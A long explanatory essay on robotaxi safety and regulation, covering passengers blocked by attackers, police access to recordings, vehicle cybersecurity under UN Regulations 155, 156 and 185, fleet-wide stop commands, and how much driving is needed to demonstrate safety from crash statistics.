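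Passengers can do little when someone attacks their robotaxi. Opening the door is dangerous, changing the destination doesn't help if the car can't get past the attacker, and the police may take several minutes to arrive. A human driver might edge forward until the attacker stepped aside, but a robotaxi yields to pedestrians and stays where it is. SFist asks whether a car under attack should try to get away even if it might hit the attacker or a bystander.

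Supporters of a permission to move can argue that passengers have given up the controls, their usual means of escape, so a company that sells driverless rides should supply a substitute. They can also argue that the permission would deter robbers. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, predicted in 2018 that pedestrians would behave with impunity around automated vehicles because they would know that the vehicles yield, and robbers can rely on the same knowledge. Some laws give human drivers who flee more protection than the general defence of necessity. Under a 2021 Oklahoma law, a driver who unintentionally injures someone while fleeing a riot is not liable if the driver took due care and reasonably believed that fleeing was necessary.

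This test depends on what a frightened person believed, and an ADS has no obvious equivalent of that belief. It would have to classify the person in front of it, who might be an attacker, or might be drunk, confused, deaf, or bending over somebody who has fallen. Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week, according to its statement in the UK government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*. Suppose an attacker blocks the car on one ride in 100,000, and a harmless person stands in the way for some time on one ride in 100. That makes about 5 attackers and 5,000 harmless people a week. Software that recognised every attacker and misjudged only 1% of the others would still send cars towards about 50 harmless people a week, ten times the number of attackers.

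Low speed reduces the danger but does not remove it. Even at walking pace, a two-tonne car can knock down an elderly person and then roll over them. The Cruise vehicle in 2023 lost track of a woman underneath it. A rule that lets cars push through people would also be dangerous in a peaceful demonstration, where a nervous passenger might feel just as threatened.

Several compromises avoid contact. The simplest is for the car to move where nobody is standing, by reversing, turning round or crossing an empty kerb. To keep this option open, it could leave a few metres free when it stops in a queue, as careful drivers do where robberies are common. The car would need permission only to break traffic rules, which California's exception for the safety of occupants arguably gives already.

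If the only way out is forward, the car could sound its horn, announce that it is recording and that police are on their way, and then creep forward without touching anyone. At 3 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car stops in about 35 centimetres, so it could approach to within half a metre and still stop in time. This would work against someone showing off for friends, but a determined robber who knows that the car will always stop can block it by standing still.

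A remote agent could use the cameras to confirm that the passenger is under threat before the car creeps forward. The EU regulation already allows such confirmations, and the ADS would still not let the car touch anyone. A passenger often understands a threat better than an agent, but passengers should not be able to trigger the manoeuvre alone, because a drunk or angry one might use it against people on a zebra crossing.

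With these safeguards, it seems justified to let the car escape through empty space or approach people slowly without contact, but not to let it push a person aside. Pushing would mainly help in the rare case where the car faces a determined attacker and has no other way out, and allowing it would put many more harmless people at risk. Forbidding it leaves passengers in that rare case less protected, so companies should at least have to answer calls from passengers in danger within seconds and connect them to the police.

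In California, it isn't clear which agency would set such a rule. The California Public Utilities Commission reviews the plan for dealing with hostile individuals, but its staff leave the vehicle's safety on public roads to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each agency could reasonably expect the other to handle the blocked car. A joint rule, or a specific test scenario in the DMV's permit process, would settle the matter.

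### Police access to recordings

The cameras that help an agent assess a threat also produce evidence. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published footage from a Waymo in an appeal for information about a hit-and-run driver. British police have the same powers over data from pilot vehicles as over data from conventional ones, although the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* cautions officers that data from pilot vehicles may be more detailed and include personal data. Victims of an incident should also be able to get the records, as far as data protection law allows.

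The privacy objection is that a fleet films far more than crimes. If 1,000 robotaxis each drive for 15 hours a day, they record 15,000 hours of street footage daily, mostly of people who never agreed to be filmed. Police could use the footage to find out who attended a protest or visited a clinic. Passengers also have reason to object to an interior camera, even though it may protect them.

Investigators could be required to get a court order that names a time and place, except when there is immediate danger to life. This would prevent general searches and preserve most of the footage's value to investigators. Companies could also delete footage after a few days unless there has been an incident. This would be compatible with the British duty to keep records of safety incidents for three years, because that duty does not cover uneventful trips.

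## Hacking and other deliberate interference

A robber who stands in front of a robotaxi exploits a rule its designers chose, whereas a hacker looks for weaknesses they didn't know about and may be able to use one against every car in the fleet.

### How an attacker differs from an accident

Accidents are roughly random. If fog blinds a sensor on one trip in 100,000 this year, it will probably do so about as often next year. But an attacker can choose when and where a failure happens, so a good safety record is little evidence that a fleet will withstand an attack. Suppose an ADS misreads a stop sign only when the sign carries a particular pattern of marks, which neither weather nor ordinary graffiti has ever produced. The fleet could drive a billion kilometres without misreading a sign, and then someone who discovers the pattern could put it on fifty signs in one night.

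An attacker who succeeds once can try again. Vehicles of one type run the same software, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

Attackers can interfere with a fleet in several ways. Remote services, such as the servers that assign trips, communicate with all the vehicles, and the update channel can replace the software in each of them. A supplier may deliver a component with a flaw or a hidden function. Someone with physical access, such as a dishonest mechanic, can usually tamper with only one car at a time but may learn from it how to attack the others. Attackers can also use misleading signs, lights or radio signals to deceive the sensors without breaking into a computer.

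### Experiments and real attacks

Researchers have often fooled vehicle sensors, but mostly in laboratories or with software that no carmaker sells. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign recognition of production cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did not transfer to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign once they have recognised it, so hiding a sign means fooling the camera throughout the approach. Storing signs also makes it easier to get a car to register a sign that isn't there, because a brief misreading is enough. The cars tested had driver assistance, whereas a robotaxi can usually also check a sign against its map.

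Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is also vulnerable. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used a laser to hide a real obstacle from a lidar. They removed 90% of the obstacle's measured points in 92.7% of attempts while the vehicle was moving. They studied the effect on driving decisions in a simulator, using open-source driving software, so the 92.7% figure is not a crash rate for any commercial robotaxi.

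As of late 2026, there seems to have been no publicly confirmed case of hackers taking over the driving of an automated fleet. The closest precedents involved either conventional vehicles or no hacking. In 2015, two researchers used a Jeep's mobile connection to take control of it on a motorway while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment was at the wheel. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2022, hackers sent dozens of human-driven Yandex taxis to the same street in Moscow, causing a traffic jam. In 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, got about 50 people to order Waymos to one dead-end street at the same time. According to Walz, Waymo stopped offering rides nearby until the next morning.

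Every booking in Walz's prank was valid, so a test for unauthorised access to the app would have found nothing wrong. The lack of a confirmed attack on a robotaxi fleet is only slightly reassuring, because fleets were small until recently and attackers had little to gain from targeting them.

### UN Regulation No. 155 step by step

Regulation No. 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles with at least one electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that controls part of the vehicle. Under the consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system (CSMS), its processes for finding and reducing the risk of attacks. These processes must cover suppliers, as well as development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of the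 type is still in use. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

The manufacturer must next identify the critical elements of the particular vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, which includes the vehicle's links with external systems. An annex lists threats it must consider, such as employees who abuse their access to servers, forged position signals, tampered updates and staff tricked into loading malware. The manufacturer must then put "proportionate" protections in place and test them.

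To approve a vehicle, the authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on the high risks. It may do this with the manufacturer. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat, tested too little or supplied too little information. This assessment is separate from the company audit, and the guidelines of the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) include a different report form for each.

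After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles continually and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". It must report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. The vehicles must supply data that investigators can use to reconstruct an attack. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and the vehicle approval may then lapse.

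The regulation also partly guards against lenient authorities. Before an authority uses its assessment methods for the first time, it must share them, including its minimum performance levels, with the other authorities, which have 14 days to comment. If a disagreement persists, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation that every authority must follow.

A yearly report is too slow for an attack that can spread in an afternoon, so timely reporting depends largely on what the authority accepts as a reasonable timeframe. The duty to look after old vehicles is hard to enforce against a company that is bankrupt. A failed robotaxi company can take its fleet off the road, but privately owned cars may remain in use for another ten years with nobody fixing their software.

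Misleading signs are another weak point, because UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a doctored stop sign does not damage any component. The annex mentions interference with sensors, so an authority could ask about such signs. But the cybersecurity team may leave them to the engineers working under ISO 21448 as a perception problem, while those engineers consider them an attack for the cybersecurity team to handle. The manufacturer should have to state which team is responsible.

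### Rating a threat under ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Manufacturers commonly use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, which closely matches the regulation, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority. Analysts using the standard rate how bad the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

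Suppose an attacker forges a command that makes a robotaxi stop on a fast road. A following driver could die, so the impact is "severe", the highest rating. One way to rate feasibility is to add points for what an attacker would need, with more points for a harder attack. The table uses the standard's suggested points for an attacker who has to work out the method alone and for one who uses a tool someone else published. The ratings are invented.

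| What the attacker needs | Working alone | With a published tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 38 | 8 |

A total of 25 or more means "very low" attack feasibility, and 13 or less means "high". In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact has a risk value of 2 at very low feasibility and 5 at high feasibility. A manufacturer might accept the first risk but could hardly accept the second. Feasibility can change even if the car doesn't, so a rating that was correct on the day of approval may be badly wrong the day after someone publishes a tool for the attack. Regulation 155 therefore requires companies to keep their assessments current.

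The impact scale doesn't measure the size of an attack well. An attack that could kill one person already gets the highest safety rating, "severe", so a potentially fatal attack on 3,000 cars is rated the same as one on a single car. Companies may add their own impact categories, and a robotaxi company should add one for the number of vehicles an attacker could affect at once.

### UN Regulation No. 156 and software updates

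Updates fix security flaws, but an attacker who gains control of the update channel can send harmful software to every vehicle. Even a genuine update may interfere with something an authority has already approved. When the EU added Regulation No. 156 to its approval rules, it gave this second danger as a reason for requiring manufacturers to have a software update management system, according to a text on EUR-Lex.

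The authority first audits that system and issues a certificate, again for up to three years. The company must be able to identify the software in its vehicles, determine which vehicles an update is compatible with, and check which other systems the update could affect. Before releasing an update, the company must also assess whether it affects safety or anything covered by a type approval. If the update affects an approval, the company must notify the authority, which may require further assessment.

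The authority then assesses the vehicle type. The vehicle must protect the authenticity and integrity of its updates. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it. If updating while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update is complete.

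Security and safety can conflict. Suppose a company discovers that outsiders can send false commands to its robotaxis. The fleet is exposed until the company fixes the flaw, but a hurried fix might make the cars brake late. The company can reduce both risks by switching off the exposed service while it tests the fix, provided the cars can drive without that service. It can then send the update to a few vehicles before the rest. Regulation 156 doesn't specify how quickly an update should spread through a fleet, so an authority should ask about this during the audit.

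The two regulations produce four separate approvals or certificates:

| Document | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 155, company certificate | The company had suitable security processes when the authority audited it | That staff will follow them in a crisis, or that any particular vehicle is secure |
| Regulation 155, vehicle approval | The company assessed the listed threats, and the authority was satisfied with the protections it sampled | That the vehicle can resist methods nobody has thought of yet |
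| Regulation 156, company certificate | The company can track its software and check the effects of a change | That the next version will drive well |
| Regulation 156, vehicle approval | The vehicle protects its updates against tampering and can recover from a failed one | That the vehicle will reject a harmful update signed with the company's own keys |

### How Regulation No. 185 uses the two regulations

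Under UN Regulation No. 157, the maker of a motorway system demonstrates the system's cybersecurity by complying with Regulation 155 and its update procedures by complying with Regulation 156. These references alone were not enough for the 2026 texts, because GTR 26 also serves countries that apply neither regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists several British proposals from 2025 for provisions on cybersecurity and software updates within the ADS rules themselves.

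The proposed guidance on reporting combines the two approaches. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a manufacturer would report any cybersecurity threat it finds to a safety-relevant ECU, in line with Regulation 155 where that regulation applies. The previous wording mentioned only a compromised ECU, so the change should bring earlier warnings. But the proposal also deletes "ADS control channel manipulated" from the description of reportable incidents. An intruder who logs in with a remote assistant's stolen password could send misleading information to the cars without tampering with any ECU. A company could argue that it need not report this, which would be bad for a fleet that depends on remote staff.

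### American requirements and limits on foreign software

The United States has no federal motor vehicle safety standard for cybersecurity. NHTSA published voluntary best practices in 2022 and can demand a recall if a vulnerability amounts to a safety defect. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible topics for the agency's new ADS guidance, and none of the chapters is specifically about cybersecurity, although the one on safety management could include it. California requires companies that want to deploy automated vehicles to certify that the vehicles meet industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyber-attacks.

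The strictest federal rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, prohibits the import and sale of connected passenger vehicles containing certain Chinese or Russian technology. From model year 2027, it covers ADS software and the software that connects a vehicle to outside networks, and from model year 2030 it also covers connectivity hardware. A supplier with Chinese or Russian owners can fall under the rule even if it operates elsewhere. Manufacturers and importers must declare that they comply. The rule exempts some older software and doesn't cover vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, including heavy driverless lorries.

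The case for the rule is that a government can order a supplier under its control to misuse the supplier's access. Testing is a poor defence, because inspectors may not find a hidden function among millions of lines of code, and the supplier could add one in a later update. A ban removes that access.

But the rule doesn't set security standards for the software it permits. An American supplier with careless password practices complies with it, and Chinese or Russian hackers can attack American software from abroad. Excluding suppliers also reduces competition and may leave more fleets dependent on the same few products. The ban is a reasonable response to the risk of state pressure on suppliers, but it can't replace a vehicle assessment like the one in Regulation 155.

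### A remote command that stops the fleet

One way to limit an attack is to stop the vehicles remotely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text of Regulation 185 put to the vote in June defines only one kind of remote support, remote termination, which disables an ADS feature. In December 2025, Australia and SAE had both proposed clarifying the provision.

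Supporters of a fleet-wide stop can point out that a company may discover a dangerous flaw while thousands of cars are on the road. Recalling the cars one by one would take days. Police may also want a way to protect the public if someone uses the vehicles as weapons.

The objection to the stop command is that it gives attackers a new target. Someone who can forge it can block a city by stopping all the automated cars, without learning how to steer one. The stoppage in Wuhan, which police suspected was a system failure rather than an attack, shows how much disruption this could cause. An attacker could also time the stoppage to coincide with an emergency, such as a wildfire evacuation. The command may also be useless in the worst case, because an intruder who controls a car's driving software may be able to make the car ignore it.

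Much of the danger of stopping a fleet comes from doing it immediately. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars averages 20 km/h, and a newly discovered flaw causes one serious crash per million kilometres. If the cars take 15 minutes to finish their trips or reach a parking place, they drive at most 15,000 kilometres in total, with about a 1.5% chance of a serious crash across the fleet. Stopping all 3,000 in their lanes at once would almost certainly do more harm. An immediate stop makes sense only when each car is much more dangerous, for example because attackers have started steering cars into people.

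A company therefore needs two commands. The ordinary one would tell cars to accept no new passengers and park somewhere safe. An attacker could still use it to cause a nuisance, but not to fill junctions with stationary cars. The emergency one would stop cars at once and should require approval from two people using separate credentials. It should also apply to only a limited number of cars or a small area at a time. Each car's own software should enforce this limit so that an intruder on the server can't remove it. These safeguards would delay a genuine fleet-wide stop by some minutes, which is acceptable unless the attackers already control the driving.

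### Whether a compromised vehicle can still stop safely

The manufacturer is responsible for both the safety case and the security assessment, but different people may write them. Under the 1958 Agreement, authorities in different countries may approve them. A German authority could approve the ADS under Regulation 155's counterpart for automated driving, Regulation 185, while a Dutch authority approves the same vehicle under Regulation 155. The German authority may assume that the fallback computer works because the Dutch authority has examined its security. But the Dutch authority may check that the manufacturer has protected the computer without asking where the car would stop if that protection failed.

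Regulation 155 mentions effects on safe operation as a possible consequence of an attack, and it requires measures to detect and prevent attacks. But it does not require the manufacturer to show that a compromised vehicle can reach an MRC. The duty under the ADS rules to bring a vehicle to a safe stop arguably applies whatever the cause, but an assessor who reads it as covering only component failures may not consider attacks.

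Evidence that a vehicle is safe when parts fail at random doesn't show that it is safe under attack. Suppose a robotaxi has two driving computers, and each fails at random once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if both run the same software, an attacker who gets into one can probably get into the other within minutes. The backup adds almost no protection against the attack, although the calculation for random faults is still correct.

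In its 2022 report, HORIBA MIRA recommended that any vehicle using wireless data should stay safe even if the signals are lost or corrupted, whether accidentally or maliciously. It also advised caution about letting remote inputs directly control a vehicle's motion. Corrupted signals are harder to handle than lost ones because a vehicle can usually detect a lost connection but may accept a false message as genuine.

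The manufacturer should therefore have to show, in the safety case for the ADS, that the vehicle can reach an MRC after a successful attack on any one of its connected systems. The authority approving the ADS should judge that evidence, with help from security specialists, because it also judges whether the stopping place is acceptable. It could ask the manufacturer to give a test team full control of the car's communications unit on a closed track, and see whether the car still finds a safe place to stop. No car can guarantee a safe stop if an intruder controls both its driving computer and its brakes, so the manufacturer should also have to show what prevents an intruder from controlling both, such as a simple brake controller that accepts no commands from outside the car.

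## How much driving would prove safety in rare events

A test team on a closed track can stage only the situations it has thought of. On public roads, others turn up unplanned, and about as often as they will after release. An obvious way to learn how an ADS copes with rare events is therefore to drive it until enough of them have happened. The usual argument that this cannot work for the tail (the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up a notable share of the risk) has three premises:

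1. The failures that matter are so rare that putting a limit on their rate takes an impractical amount of driving.
2. However far the vehicles drive, some kinds of event will not have occurred yet.
3. Software and operating areas change along the way, so earlier miles are weaker evidence about the present vehicle.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument at NASA before robotaxis existed, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which dealt with software for uses such as aircraft control. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for one failure. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London published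 a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also doubted that other kinds of evidence could make up for the missing test hours for the most extreme requirements.

Safety is easier to prove by testing for cars than for aircraft. American drivers cause about one death per 92 million miles, or one per 3.7 million hours at 25 mph (40 km/h). That rate is just outside what Butler and Finelli called "ultrareliability", fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. They also thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas a robotaxi company runs thousands, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to cars.

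### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the earlier example of 300 ambulance encounters, a tester who sees n clean trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

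The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and the approximation works when p is small. A trial can be a mile, an hour or an encounter with an ambulance.

In *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance needed without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

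This is the minimum distance, and one death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Showing that an ADS is better than human drivers takes much more driving than showing that it is no worse. For an ADS whose true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising the chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

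The blog Driverless Future objected that the calculation counts deaths, although several people can die in one crash. It counted fatal crashes instead, which raised the required distance to 291 million miles. Waymo's researchers point out that a crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so a company that counts every crash involving one of its cars should compare itself with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. That correction raises the human benchmark and shortens the required distance. Neither correction is likely to change the result by more than a factor of two, so the premise doesn't depend on them.

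### The same calculation for one emergency

Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles, such as an officer waving traffic down the wrong side of the road past a crash. A manufacturer wants to show that its vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of these encounters. With p = 0.01, the formula gives 299 encounters in a row without a failure, which would take about 299 million miles of driving.

The distance depends mainly on how common the situation is. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

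| How often the situation arises | Miles for 299 encounters | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 3 million | 5 days |
| Once in a million miles | 299 million | 17 months |
| Once in 100 million miles | 29.9 billion | 144 years |

The same miles can count towards every kind of emergency at once, but requiring a clean record would reject good vehicles. A vehicle that fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a failure. If an authority required a clean record in 20 kinds of emergency, that vehicle would pass all of them about once in 400 attempts. Allowing one failure in each kind would be fairer, but it would raise the number of encounters needed for each from 299 to 473.

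### Larger fleets and less severe crashes

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported in March 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, or 1.3 million miles in little more than two days. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance that Kalra and Paddock had considered too great to drive before release.

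The figures in the billions also assume that the ADS is only slightly better than human drivers. If it instead caused 80% fewer deaths, it would have an 87% chance of causing two deaths or fewer in about 580 million miles, which would be enough to show that it beats the human average. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. With so few deaths, testers need exact statistical methods. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, criticises the estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also hardly matters at 5 billion miles, where about 43 deaths would be expected.

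Another way to shorten the wait is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still stop most of them from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. This condition is hard to meet, because a company chooses where and when its test cars drive.

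The method also assumes that minor crashes predict serious ones. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the streets where it operates has about 18 injury crashes for each one that seriously injures or kills someone. For Waymo's own cars, the ratio is about 61 to 1. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate would have been too high for Waymo, but it could be too low for a vehicle that brakes well yet sometimes drives into floodwater.

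### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The largest comparison of driverless and human crash rates is Waymo's own, on its Safety Impact page. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt. The counts below are inferred from Waymo's published figures. Their 95% intervals are approximate and use exact Poisson limits, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates.

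| Outcome | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are too large for chance to plausibly explain. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the method was peer-reviewed in a scientific journal, and outsiders can repeat the calculation using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% compared with human drivers of recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

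The criticisms mostly concern how widely the result applies. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objections that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, wrote that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges that the comparison leaves out motorways, involves hardly any snow and does not adjust for the time of day. It also uses the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. The comparison therefore cannot show that an ADS meets the UN standard of a competent and careful driver.

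Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" rather than serious until it has obtained the police report. With three serious crashes on record, two more confirmed by late reports would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. More importantly, the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police records treat human-driven cars the same way. If a badly placed robotaxi causes two other cars to collide, the comparison leaves that crash out.

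Waymo says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them as a separate category. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would cause about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would have fallen just short of their minimum of 275 million miles. Waymo's record does include a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash counts in the comparison because human drivers' statistics also include vehicles that were merely hit.

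### What a good average leaves out

A situation that arises once in a million miles occurs about 271 times in 271 million miles. If the fleet mishandled it every time, and one failure in 200 seriously injured someone, the failures would cause one or two serious crashes on average. Those could be among the three that Waymo recorded, and its serious-crash rate would still be 95% below that of human drivers. A vehicle could therefore fail every time in one kind of emergency and still have a record this good. A failure that delays an ambulance instead of causing a crash doesn't appear in the crash rate.

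Waymo's results varied widely by type of crash, which an overall average would not show. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of the injury crashes, were only 48% below it. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

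Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The article judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78. When the Waymo did contribute, it was usually too cautious, and its biggest mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place.

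In the worst example, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for motorways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got round it. Just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. The comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it happened on a motorway. It would probably have excluded the crash on an ordinary street too, because the collision was between the other two vehicles.

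School buses are another example. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. According to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch, federal investigators opened an inquiry after Waymos reportedly passed school buses illegally about 20 times in Austin. Waymo's comparison shows no serious injuries in 21 million miles in the same city. Both can be true because a car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody.

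Only a count of encounters and failures, like the one suggested earlier for emergency vehicles, would reveal such weaknesses.

### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

Counting encounters works only for situations that someone has put on a list. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before:

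chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events seen

Suppose a fleet has logged ten unusual events: four ambulances, three dead traffic lights, a fallen tree, a loose horse and a strip of police tape. Three kinds have occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 3/10. To see why, imagine that one of the ten, picked at random, had happened last. It would have been new at the time only if it was the tree, the horse or the tape.

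The distribution of kinds determines how fast this chance falls with more driving. If there are only 50 kinds and all are equally common, a fleet soon meets them all. A heavy-tailed distribution has endlessly many kinds, each rarer than the last. For example, the second most common kind might be a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on.

| Unusual events seen | Chance that the next is new, 50 equal kinds | The same, heavy tail |
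|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 7% |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion | 2% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

With this heavy tail, a company has to drive 100 times as far to make surprises ten times rarer. If it fixes every kind of failure as soon as it first occurs, all the remaining risk lies in kinds it hasn't seen, and doubling its total mileage removes only 29% of that risk. Nobody knows the distribution for road traffic, and the estimate also depends on how finely analysts sort the events. If they count police tape and a fallen cable as different kinds, they find more new kinds than if they call both "thin barriers".

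An ADS can still handle some kinds of events it has never encountered, however, such as by braking for a horse because it is a large moving object. Suppose a fleet has an unusual event every 10,000 miles and has already had 10,000 of them, so that in the heavy-tailed case 0.7% of the next ones are of a new kind. If it handles 19 out of 20 new kinds correctly, it mishandles one about every 29 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would do so about seven times a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, which the Good–Turing estimate does not measure.

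Designers can make up for not knowing about particular events by giving the vehicle good general responses, such as slowing down early when it cannot make sense of the scene. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call for this kind of resilience. ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a system fault, expects developers to argue that few unknown triggers of dangerous behaviour remain. But Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit, and that some unknown triggers will inevitably remain in a complex system.

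### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. If a company releases new software, the old record no longer describes the current vehicle. Suppose a release stays in service for six weeks, in which the fleet drives 24 million miles without a death. Those miles alone show only that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eleven times the human rate. Over the same distance, the release meets a once-in-a-million-miles emergency 24 times. Even if it handles all 24 correctly, its true failure rate in that emergency could be as high as 12%.

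Discarding all earlier evidence would be too strict, because an update seldom changes everything. Waymo pools data across its releases, as researchers on older safety features have done, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Some evidence also suggests that its updates have not made the average worse. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March, and the reduction was still 82% three months and about 50 million miles later. If the injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen to about 79%.

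But a stable average is weak evidence about one rare ability. An update that improved ordinary braking but made the ADS ignore police tape would probably leave the average the same or better. A company that wants to reuse evidence from before an update should have to show which behaviours the update could have affected, and test those again.

Updates can also improve a vehicle, and a company might hope to extrapolate from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on experimental data. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first bugs. To reach the reliability needed for an aircraft, they would have had to remove 23 bugs. Testing reveals the most frequent bugs first, so each one takes longer to find than the last. Finding the 23rd alone would have taken an expected 340,000 years of testing. Road vehicles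 need less testing than that, but their developers also find the common problems first.

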